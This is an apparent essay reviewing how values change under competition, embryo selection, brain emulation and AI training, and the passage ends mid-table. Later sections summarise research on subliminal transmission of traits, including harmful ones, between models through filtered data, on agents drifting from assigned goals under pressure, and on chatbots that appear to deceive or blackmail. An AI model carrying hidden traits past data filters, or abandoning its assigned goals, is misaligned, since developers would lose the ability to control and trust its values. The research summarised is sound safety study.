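Bostrom mostly describes which values selection might remove, while Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) tries to predict which would remain. Hanson points out that people rarely want descendants as such. They have a mix of habits and desires that led their ancestors to have children, and these can stop working in a new environment, as the desire for sex did once there was contraception. A mind that knew it wanted descendants and could reason about how to have them would cope better with change. Hanson expects most minds, biological or artificial, to be like this after enough further evolution.

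He thinks that social control would change only the methods by which minds pursue the goal of having descendants. If crowds punish those who break their norms, selection favours minds that please crowds. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours minds that are good at winning its approval. The same applies to altruism. If someone has fewer descendants because they built a useful bridge, others benefit from the bridge, but fewer people in later generations will be inclined to build one.

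In an afterword, Hanson concedes that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the way to have the most descendants might also serve other values, though he adds that such an arrangement could be hard to maintain. The concession matters because a strategy's success usually depends on what everyone else is doing. A mind that keeps its promises, for example, does well among others that keep theirs but badly among cheats. If competition can lead to several stable outcomes, the values people start with could influence which one they reach.

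Hanson later changed his mind about how different from us evolved minds would be. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression rather than to make decisions. Minds declare values partly to show who their allies are, and treating something as sacred does this effectively. Since different alliances need different markers, evolved minds would profess a variety of values, much as humans do now.

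This makes the future more familiar but doesn't necessarily preserve much. A mind that praises friendship to keep its allies but drops its friends whenever that benefits it doesn't really value friendship. Hanson says, however, that the gap between professed and real priorities has to shrink when others can watch a mind's decisions. Bostrom's auditors might therefore do some good, even though they would make extravagant displays pointless. If they could check whether a mind really cared about its friends, caring about them might be the easiest way to pass the inspection.

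One of Hanson's readers asks what these minds would want to reproduce. Nobody would be satisfied with a million descendants that were mindless frogs. A mind that wants descendants needs some standard for what counts as one, and that standard could preserve some of its current values. Selection would act on the standard too, since a mind with a strict standard may leave fewer descendants than one with a loose standard.

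### Does the competition have to last?

These predictions all assume that competition continues. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what could stop it. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether that direction is bad. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming left people sicker and worse nourished than foragers, but it gave them the numbers to win most fights over territory. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it can't have been a mistake, because no one was in a position to choose.

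Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Bostrom's preferred remedy, a singleton, is a broader version of this idea. There has never been a world government, though political units have grown larger over the very long run, which might suggest that they will keep merging. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the Earth can support life. If Hanson is right, it would also have to withstand selection for minds that are good at influencing it.

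Strong coordination between independent powers might work as well. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing with no outside authority to enforce the rules. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved along by one spot each day. States have coordinated in a similar way on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. More ambitious agreements would need reliable ways to check that everyone complied. Assadi's discouraging example is a 2015 programming contest that invited entrants to write weapons-inspection software with a hidden flaw. The winning program looked sound but would certify an object containing very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon.

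If defence had a strong advantage over attack, people could ignore their competitors and live as they pleased without needing an agreement. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distances in outer space might one day protect people in the same way.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these conditions holds, its probability is at least the chance of no world government, multiplied by the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, multiplied by the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the first two. If each chance is a half, the product is 12.5 per cent. Each would have to be about a fifth for the product to fall below 1 per cent. Assadi recommends no particular numbers and wants only to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility. Allowing for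 a chance of extinction lowers the result proportionately.

The argument's weak point is its use of "inevitable". Competition could continue for ever and still favour values that people would have chosen, or it could settle into one of several stable states depending on where it started. The product is a lower bound only if these possibilities are ruled out.

Competition looks weak at present. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them poorer. Wealth allows countries to afford such choices, and technology changes so quickly that the conditions of competition usually shift before selection can eliminate a disadvantageous value. Neither the wealth nor the pace of change is sure to last. If invention eventually slows, a value that puts its holders at a 1 per cent disadvantage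 could keep doing so for hundreds of rounds of competition.

### Do costly values have to make their holders less successful?

Even under fierce competition, selection acts on what minds do. A patient mind that loves leisure could see that resting now would ruin its prospects, so it could work as hard as any rival and rest once it was safe. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the earliest version of this argument and connects it with defence, suggesting that people whose values would put them at a disadvantage might compete hard until nobody could attack them, then use their gains to pursue what they cared about. If minds with different values all followed the same strategy during the competition, their values would make no difference to their success and the selection term would be zero.

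But a patient mind and its successors have to keep the same values. Someone who works without rest for a thousand years to earn a holiday may no longer want it. To prevent this, the mind has to check every copy and every improvement to itself, and turn down useful changes that it can't verify. A rival that is happy for any capable successor to inherit its power can skip the checks. If checking slows copying by 1 per cent, the table above applies to the careful minds just as it does to the minds that rest. On this view, competition might always have some effect on which values survive, because caring about what one's successors value itself puts a mind at a disadvantage.

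Careless minds, however, leave successors that resemble them less, and some of those successors will be careful. So competition probably favours some intermediate amount of checking, which might be higher where resources are already taken and lower on a frontier where the fastest win. Human history loosely fits this, since the most powerful societies today are not the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly. But nobody knows how much effort checking would take for a mind that could read its own code. If it took almost none, the patient strategy might work after all.

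### Do copies have to take after their parents?

Selection can build up over many rounds only if copies resemble their parents, and copies often don't share their parents' values. A small amount of persuasion can completely cancel a small handicap. Suppose that in each round one in 200 of the copies made by minds that never rest takes up resting, perhaps because the resting minds are persuasive. The share of resting minds then stops falling at 50 per cent. If one in 100 takes it up, resting eventually spreads to everyone.

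In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) shows how large this effect can be. He simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, and each learner copied five singers from the previous generation. In one version, simple songs attracted more learners, and songs became simpler. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some of the details, and songs became simpler by about the same amount. In a third, singers of complicated songs had the most prestige and attracted the most learners, so selection favoured complexity. Songs still became simpler, because forgetting removed more complexity than selection could restore.

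A value that successful people hold could decline in the same way if it is hard to learn, and one that disadvantages its holders could survive if it is easy to learn. Nettle thinks change during transmission almost always matters more in culture than in genetics, because cells copy DNA regardless of its content, while people reshape what they learn to suit their purposes.

Selection can favor a value even when many people raised with it abandon it. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control. Many members leave, but the average Hutterite woman has nine children, so the group has kept growing. At that rate it could lose two-thirds of each generation and still grow, if those who stayed had equally large families.

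Brain emulation would make the inheritance of values more like genetic inheritance, at least at the moment of copying. Unlike a child, who can reject everything its parents believe, a new copy of an emulation would start with all of its original's values, though it could change its mind later. Selection could begin before any new kinds of mind appeared because, as Bostrom points out, some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would gladly give up leisure to make more. The more closely the copies resembled them, the faster their attitude to leisure would spread.

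## What happens to values when minds can be edited or copied?

Children could also come to resemble their parents more closely than they do now. Grace points out that if parents could choose their children's dispositions, they could leave their wealth and influence to heirs who shared their values, which seems to help those values last. But she gives several reasons to expect values to change anyway.

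Values can spread through differences in family size. Suppose half the population loves large families and has three children per couple, the other half has two, and people marry within their own group. If every child takes after its parents, people who love large families make up 60 per cent of the next generation and 88 per cent after five generations. If instead a quarter of the children in each group adopt the other group's view, the share levels off at about 59 per cent. Children who reject their parents' values currently weaken this selection, so parents who could prevent that would strengthen it.

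Parents may also not want copies of themselves. Grace imagines parents who like fudge but would rather not pass that on, and who want their children to work harder than they do. If every couple asks for a child slightly more hardworking than they are, the whole population becomes more hardworking each generation. Each couple has thought about its own child, but nobody has chosen a society in which everyone works harder. Part of the appeal of a work ethic is that it puts a child ahead of other people's children, and this advantage disappears once they all have it.

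Grace's remaining worry is that values might shift as a by-product of choices about something else.

### Traits that move together

Animal breeders have a formula for such by-products, which they call correlated responses. Suppose parents select for diligence, and some of the genes that make people diligent also make them less playful. Then

change in playfulness = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* × *σ*

Here *i* is the intensity of selection, meaning how many standard deviations the chosen group is above the average in diligence. *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of diligence and playfulness, where heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. The genetic correlation *r* measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits are related, and *σ* is the standard deviation of playfulness.

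Selection shifts the genetic influences on diligence by *i* × *h*₁ standard deviations. The genetic influences on playfulness shift by *r* times as many of their own standard deviations. Each of those equals *h*₂ × *σ* on the scale of playfulness, which gives the formula *i* × *h*₁ × *r* × *h*₂ × *σ*.

Suppose the intensity is 1, both heritabilities are 0.5 and the genetic correlation is −0.2. The square roots of the heritabilities multiply to 0.5, so playfulness falls by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, which a survey could easily miss. If the numbers stayed the same for ten generations, though, the average person would be less playful than about 84 per cent of people today. Price's selection term for playfulness would be negative throughout, even though no parent had considered playfulness.

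The sign of the genetic correlation between traits matters as much as its size. If diligence and kindness were positively correlated, parents who selected for diligence only to help their children succeed would also make the population kinder.

### What parents can choose now

Parents who use IVF can already choose among their embryos. A laboratory reads an embryo's DNA from a few cells and adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to produce a polygenic score. By 2025, American companies including Herasight and Nucleus Genomics were offering scores for intelligence and for diseases, including psychiatric conditions such as schizophrenia. Intelligence is a capacity rather than a value, so any effect on values would mostly be a by-product.

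Genetic scores are still weak predictors of traits. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest score for IQ would gain about 2.5 points over an average embryo. They also studied 28 large families with adult children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. Scores have improved since then, but those for personality traits still explain at most a few per cent of the differences between people.

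A couple with five embryos therefore has much less power than the breeder in the hypothetical case. Suppose a score explains 5 per cent of the variation in diligence across the population. Siblings differ genetically less than strangers do, so choosing the highest-scoring embryo of five raises diligence by only about 0.18 standard deviations. With the same genetic correlation and equal heritabilities, playfulness falls by about 0.04 standard deviations, and only in families that use the service. Ordinary cultural change would have a much larger effect. Better scores would increase these shifts somewhat, but the genetic differences among five siblings are limited, so larger shifts would require many more embryos or direct editing.

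Embryo editing is much further from changing values. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans for research on editing embryos to prevent disease. Editing is better suited to these aims when a condition depends on one or a few genes. Behavioural traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, many of which researchers haven't identified, and each edit risks damaging something else.

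### A drug that changes what people want

Drugs can change desires in weeks. Semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1, treats diabetes and obesity, and some patients who took it said they had also lost interest in alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), Hendershot and colleagues tested this on 48 adults with the disorder who were not seeking treatment. For nine weeks, half received low doses of semaglutide and half a placebo. Weekly alcohol craving fell more in the semaglutide group than in the placebo group (a standardised effect of 0.39). The semaglutide group also drank less per drinking day, and less in a laboratory session where alcohol was freely available, but they didn't drink on fewer days.

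The trial was small and short, and an earlier trial of a related drug, exenatide, was less encouraging. Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 patients either exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks and found no significant overall difference in the number of heavy drinking days.

Even if semaglutide reduces alcohol cravings as much as Hendershot's team found, it would be changing a passing want, not a value. A drinker who cares about his health and his children may find that those values guide his evenings for the first time in years, because the craving that competed with them is weaker. But the drug could also weaken a want that supports a value. Someone who sees friends mainly over drinks might see them less often, and might in time care less about them.

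Semaglutide's effect probably wears off after people stop taking it. A year after patients in a large obesity trial stopped, they had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost, so their appetite had presumably returned. A person on such a drug can stop taking it and compare the two states, which someone whose parents chose her genes cannot do.

### Why a few minds could fill an economy

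Brain emulation can change which values prevail without anyone altering a mind. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares making an emulation to moving a program onto a new kind of computer. Engineers would need to understand the small parts of the brain well enough to reproduce them, but not why the whole works. The copy would therefore keep desires that no longer served any purpose. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that emulations would have mostly the same range of desires as humans.

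Copying changes how common each person's desires are. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who thinks a copy is worth making if its wages would cover the minimum standard of living it needs for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start life in debt for its own hardware. Lawyers who reason this way will keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to their minimum. Those who want more have to leave the trade, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of whoever would accept the least.

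Even if most emulations refuse to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones are enough, provided they can do the work and nobody stops them. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with what Hanson calls "extreme and pliable values", since those people could best repay the cost of their copies.

Hanson expects many rounds of selection to favour emulations whose choices, including choices about training and rest, bring the best long-term return. These emulations would give up luxuries that didn't pay for themselves. Emulations that made copies just because they liked having them would spread quickly but run out of money. He thinks the desire for children might be the hardest value to change, and also one of the least profitable, because an adult copy can start work at once.

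If ordinary people owned stock in the new economy, they could grow richer even as their share of total wealth and population shrank.

### How far would the chosen few differ from us?

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicts that most wages would go to about a thousand "clans", each comprising all the copies of one original human. Choosing a thousand people from eight billion would be stronger selection than any animal breeder could achieve. If employers could pick the thousand most productive people, and productivity followed a bell curve, those people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean.

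Copying also reproduces the whole person, including the effects of upbringing and experience, so heritability drops out of the breeder's formula and the ordinary correlation between two traits replaces the genetic one. If productivity had a correlation of −0.2 with playfulness, the chosen thousand would be about 1.1 standard deviations less playful than average. One round of choosing would have as much effect as ten generations of selection in the earlier case. Real employers would choose less accurately, and correlations measured in ordinary people may not hold at such extremes. But the calculation shows how a weak correlation in the general population could produce a marked difference in the emulated one.

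Hanson applies what social scientists know about people in general to emulations, which is a problem if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. A critique on Econlib (2016) asks why those employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like humans. Hanson does expect the chosen people to be unusual, as elite as Olympic champions and mostly workaholics. He also expects them to be sociable, agreeable and often married, because productive people today tend to be. But averages can't show whether the very best workers, a few extraordinary individuals, fit that description.

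Poverty and age would change emulations' values further. Hanson thinks the modern taste for leisure, travel and variety is partly a return to the attitudes of foragers, which wealth has made affordable. Emulations on low wages would move back towards the values of farmers and care more about work, honour, hierarchy and religion. Most would also have minds aged fifty or older, the age at which he expects productivity to peak, and older people tend to prefer peace to excitement. The two influences can conflict. For example, poverty would make emulations readier for war, while age would make them less so.

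Editing plays only a small part in this forecast. Hanson assumes that brains are too complicated to redesign and that engineers will find perhaps a thousand useful adjustments. He therefore doubts that emulations would lose any major human capacity, and thinks they would more likely lose some of their inclination to use such capacities. For example, they could still make art or raise children but would seldom want to. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, serve as shared standards or are common to most mammals, because so much else in the mind depends on them.

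Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between similar decision-makers, draws out the moral consequences in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*. Many of the predictions he lists come from Hanson's book, and he inferred others from it.

| What emulations might care about | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | More | They don't eat animals or test drugs on them, so they have no practice to excuse |
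| Wild nature | Less | They can visit virtual parks and don't fear that losing nature will kill them |
| Other people's suffering | Less | They rarely suffer themselves |
| The survival of each copy | Less | Emulations that refuse to make short-lived copies lose work |
| People outside their own group | More | Few have children, and caring for one's own can make people more hostile to outsiders |

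Some of these predictions conflict. An emulation might object to factory farms because it doesn't need them, yet be unmoved by the animals' suffering because it has forgotten what pain is like. Low pay would also leave it little to donate. Oesterheld suggests such arguments should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most, partly because he expects more regulation than Hanson does. That seems about right for the individual rows. The argument that copies of a few willing people could fill the economy is stronger, because it doesn't depend on guesses about the psychology of emulations in general.

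### Loyal copies

Carl Shulman thinks competition would favour superorganisms, which are further from ordinary human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he describes a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its goals.

Shulman starts by noting that human productivity varies a lot over a day. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. He guesses that this could multiply output severalfold. It would also require an enormous number of deletions, and emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Those that regarded deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening would accept it, and they could outbid the others for hardware.

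Some people already think in roughly this way. In a survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. But the survey is limited evidence that people would be ready to be deleted, because surviving as the only copy is easier to accept than dying while a copy carries on.

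Loyalty could develop even among emulations that start out selfish. Suppose an emulation cares only about its own future and is about to become two copies. If it cares equally about both, it has a reason to make each care about the other. A group could also test saved copies in staged situations, keep the ones that proved loyal, and replace each working copy before experience changed its values.

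Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping values shared has large drawbacks and is less necessary than Shulman supposes. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into a single mind, so a group that kept returning to one saved version would innovate less. Property rights and contracts already let people with different goals work together, and an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its expenses. Hanson expects some selection for emulations that accept such terms calmly, but much less than a superorganism would need.

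Hanson and Shulman disagree about how much of a person's ordinary self-concern would survive. Under Hanson's contracts, an emulation can still have friends, a favourite song and plans for its savings, so long as it can pay its rent. In Shulman's superorganism, any of these might be a reason to go back to an earlier copy. Hanson's reply is persuasive for jobs in which workers must learn from each task. It is weaker for short, repetitive jobs, where little learning would be lost, and for armies, where a government might gladly give up some innovation for loyalty.

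### How far has emulation got?

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* sets out what a working emulation would need, including a map of the connections between neurons, a model of hormones and other chemical influences, and some way for activity to change the wiring. No existing model, even of a worm, has all the necessary parts.

The fruit fly has received the most attention. A map published in 2024 covers the whole brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the points where neurons connect. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains what a model has to add to such a map. The map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signal is, how it changes with learning, or what happens when the brain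 releases a chemical such as octopamine. A team at Berkeley filled the gaps by giving every neuron the same electrical properties and estimating the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. Their model can trace a signal from the fly's sugar sensors to the neuron that extends its feeding tube. The team tested the model's predictions on live flies and confirmed some but not all of them.

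These gaps may matter more for values than for feeding. Much of what a person cares about probably depends on connections that experience has strengthened or weakened, and on chemistry that affects large parts of the brain at once. An emulation that got these wrong could know the names of the original person's friends but feel nothing for them.

Lifelike behaviour doesn't prove that a brain has been copied accurately, because a simulated body can move like a fly without a copy of a fly's brain controlling it. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body and hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed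 that a neural network based on a worm's wiring could also drive a digital fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

In September, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map so far. It has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and programmers soon had it playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber demonstration was trained on a single track and made little use of what the fly could see.

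Larger simulations are less faithful. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and draws on general databases of cell types and connections. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. Asimov Press reports that the simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The smallest detail visible in the scan was far larger than a cell, so nobody would expect the simulation to share his values.

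*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In November 2026, a Stanford initiative announced plans to build a digital twin of the human brain from data that scientists will spend five years collecting. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether such a twin is feasible or useful. According to the Asimov Press essay, a human emulation is plausible within the next few decades.

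Hanson's forecast also assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will still be less than halfway to human abilities. Oesterheld thought it plausible that AI would arrive before emulations, and the slow progress from worms to flies makes his view look more likely. If he is right, emulations might never dominate an economy, and their values would matter mainly to the people who chose to become them.

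### Who does the editing?

Suppose a man who keeps his Saturdays free to coach his daughter's football team could edit his own mind. He would probably keep his desire to coach and remove the procrastination that leaves him with work to finish at the weekend. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) found that young adults were much less willing to take a drug to improve traits they saw as central to who they were, such as kindness, than one to improve their alertness. People who edited themselves might therefore leave most of their deepest values alone. They would also choose different edits, so the population could stay varied.

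Parents who could choose a son's traits before his birth might want one who worked harder and cared less about winning their approval. Parents usually want their children to be happy as well as successful, which protects more human values than pursuing success alone would. But Oesterheld worries that if emulations of children adapted better to the new economy, ruthless countries and psychopathic parents would be the most willing to have children scanned. Psychopathy is partly inherited, so these parents' children might have less sympathy for others than most children do.

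An employer who could edit an emulated worker's values would first target his wish to have Saturdays off. Leisure, family and the fear of deletion all compete with work. If the worker is a teacher, the employer has good reason to keep his patience and his skill with children, but none to keep his love for his own daughter. Hanson mentions that employers could use the equivalent of drugs or even torture on emulations, though he doesn't advocate this and suspects that ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary. An employer who can choose among millions of applicants can instead copy someone who never wanted Saturdays off.

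A state might care a great deal about which orders a mind would refuse. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army and police with copies of one tested mind and replace them regularly, so that their loyalties never shifted. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Either way, the value most at risk is the independence that has sometimes led soldiers to disobey.

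Controlling his own edits might not protect the man for long. If rivals have edited themselves to work through weekends, he may have to make the same changes an employer would have made, just to find work. Shulman expects that competition could push whole populations into edits that raise output at some risk of madness or changed values. A law could require consent for every edit, but consent means less when someone else holds a saved copy of the mind. An employer could make that copy the same offer a thousand times from the same starting point, changing the wording each time, and keep a version that agreed.

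## Do minds built from scratch carry human values?

An emulated worker would start out as a copy of someone who loved his daughter, even if his employer heavily edited him afterwards. An AI system instead starts as a network of random numbers, which its developers adjust until the system does well at its tasks, so it must acquire any human values it has during that process.

### The contingency argument

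One reason to doubt that minds built from scratch will carry human values is that those values look like accidents of human history. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this case at length. It traces friendship to our ancestors' need for allies, and romantic love to how they mated. Empathy may have begun as a shortcut for predicting other apes. These feelings evolved before our ancestors could reason explicitly about whom it was useful to help, and they broadened into a goodwill that people can extend to almost anyone.

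A species with a different history might have ended up without that goodwill. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups could have evolved an exact instinct for kinship, sensing that one individual shared half of their ancestry and another an eighth. They could have made alliances with everyone else by explicit agreement and cooperated well without ever feeling warmly towards a stranger.

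AI is further from us than such aliens would be, since it doesn't evolve by passing on genes in a social group. *If Anyone Builds It* compares it to a robot arm. A metal arm with an electric motor can lift things without soft skin or a blood supply, though someone who had seen only living arms might expect every arm to need them. Living arms need them mostly because of what evolution can easily build. Similarly, an AI system might cooperate, keep its word and explore its surroundings for reasons unrelated to friendship, honour or curiosity.

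The supplement adds that culture was contingent too. It credits much of the decline of slavery to the Christian belief that God made all human beings, which may have spread partly because it moved Christians to send out missionaries. If moral progress depended on such a coincidence, nobody could make an AI system good just by raising it like a child, because a different kind of mind would react differently to the same upbringing. The historical claim is the weakest part of this argument, because Buddhists and Stoics reached versions of universal concern by other routes. The idea may therefore be less of an accident than the supplement suggests, although neither group abolished slavery.

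The contingency of human values also bears on whether losing them would be bad. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that someone slipped him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief might still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers think our evolutionary history undermines our reasons for holding our values in the same way, because natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was right.

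The broadest version of this argument discredits every value, including any that we might use to choose better ones. Narrower versions discredit only particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's welfare. If they are right, a machine that inherited everything humans care about would inherit some mistakes. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and the broadest ones arguably the least plausible. Moral facts may instead depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. In that case the accidental origin of our values doesn't discredit them, but it also doesn't give a mind with other attitudes a reason to adopt them.

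None of this proves that AI systems will lack human values. A photocopier can reproduce a letter without resembling the person who wrote it. Whether AI systems have human values depends on whether training copies values as well as words.

### What a system can learn from text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting what comes next in large amounts of human writing. To predict how a letter of apology continues, a model has to track what counts as an injury and what people think would make up for it. It can learn this without having evolved in a tribe, because the text already contains the results of that evolution. The contingency argument is therefore much weaker against the claim that machines will acquire human concepts, including moral ones.

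An AI that learns to understand human values won't necessarily care about them. A detective can learn to predict a murderer without wanting anyone dead, and human writing contains murderers as well as saints. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry, a philosopher who writes about evolution, thinks chatbots that seem to deceive or blackmail people are mostly continuing a story. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI would say, and in a romance it will declare undying love. Boudry uses this to play down the apparent malice of current systems, but it is just as good a reason to be suspicious of their apparent kindness.

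If a value is a goal that a mind cares about across many situations, we can't learn from one conversation whether a model holds it or only expresses it. We would get better evidence by putting the model in situations unlike those in its training and giving it reasons to act against the value. A model that praises honesty should also admit a mistake when the admission lowers its score, when it has reason to believe that nobody will check, and when the user would prefer a lie. Atif, Saha and Choudhury, whose own experiment is described below, cite a finding by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) that models' choices in concrete scenarios often differ from the values they state. This gap shows that questionnaires are a poor way to find a model's values, but it doesn't show that the model has none, since humans have the same gap.

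Researchers could also examine a model's internal activity. If they found a pattern that represented honesty, and altering it changed the model's choices in many unrelated situations, that would be evidence that the value influences the model's decisions.

A model could pass every test of its values by imitating them without holding them. This matters less than it seems for predicting a value's influence, because influence depends on what the model does. But nobody can test every situation, and a model that only imitates a value could behave differently in untested situations from one that holds it.

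### How training gives a model its values

After learning from text, a model goes through post-training, in which developers teach it to answer as they want. Usually it first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better (preference optimisation). Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the values models expressed at successive points in this process. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models they studied, supervised fine-tuning generally set the values, and preference optimisation on popular datasets rarely changed them much.

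They then built an artificial set of preferences with values they could control, and trained models on it with different algorithms. The models ended up with different values even though the data were the same. A company might therefore switch to a more efficient algorithm, keep its data and reviewers, and release a model with different values from the last one. Nobody would have chosen the change, so it would count as value drift even though the company had full control of the process.

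Traits can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. In other experiments by the team, harmful tendencies also passed between models through filtered numbers.

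A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let Δ be the change that turned the common starting model into the owl-loving teacher, and let *J* describe how much each output moves when each of the model's internal numbers moves. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's internal numbers in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

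Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the lists are about. A student with a different starting point is wired differently, so the same numbers push it in a different direction.

A fondness for owls is hardly a value, but the result matters because companies often train new models on the output of older ones, and a filter that screens the data for signs of bad values would have let these lists through. Developers might therefore have less control over Price's transmission term than they think.

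### Do values drift once a system is in use?

Most studies of drift in finished systems measure drift from goals or roles that someone has assigned. Arike, Donoway, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Each agent received a goal in a simulated trading task and then faced pressure to pursue a different one. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But every agent drifted to some extent, especially over long tasks and under hostile pressure.

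One cause seems to be something like habit. As the record of an agent's past actions grew, the agent became more likely to continue the same pattern, even if it no longer served the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that draws on the same code, likewise concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

Pressure can also come from other agents. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) placed models in simulated social networks and asked them questions such as whether they personally valued promoting green energy. They told each model its previous answer and what share of its peers disagreed, then had it answer yes or no. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini would switch when only a minority did. On questions about core values, models rarely switched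 from yes to no but easily switched from no to yes. A one-word answer can't show whether a model changed what it cared about or just agreed with the group, and these were small models that newer ones have since replaced.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, ran a larger experiment with simulated people. They gave models the backgrounds of 1,238 participants in the World Values Survey, along with a summary of each person's values and a random style of conversation. The experiment used two scales for values. One ran from traditional to secular, and the other from "survival", which puts economic and physical security first, to "self-expression", which puts more weight on autonomy and tolerance. The simulated people talked in pairs about topics connected with their work, such as limits on farmers' use of water. There were 3,895 conversations, and each simulated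 person remembered a summary of the earlier ones. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged what values they expressed.

| Model | Clearly expressed the assigned values at first | Drifted later | Traditional and survival values, as assigned | Same, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 10.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 39.2% |

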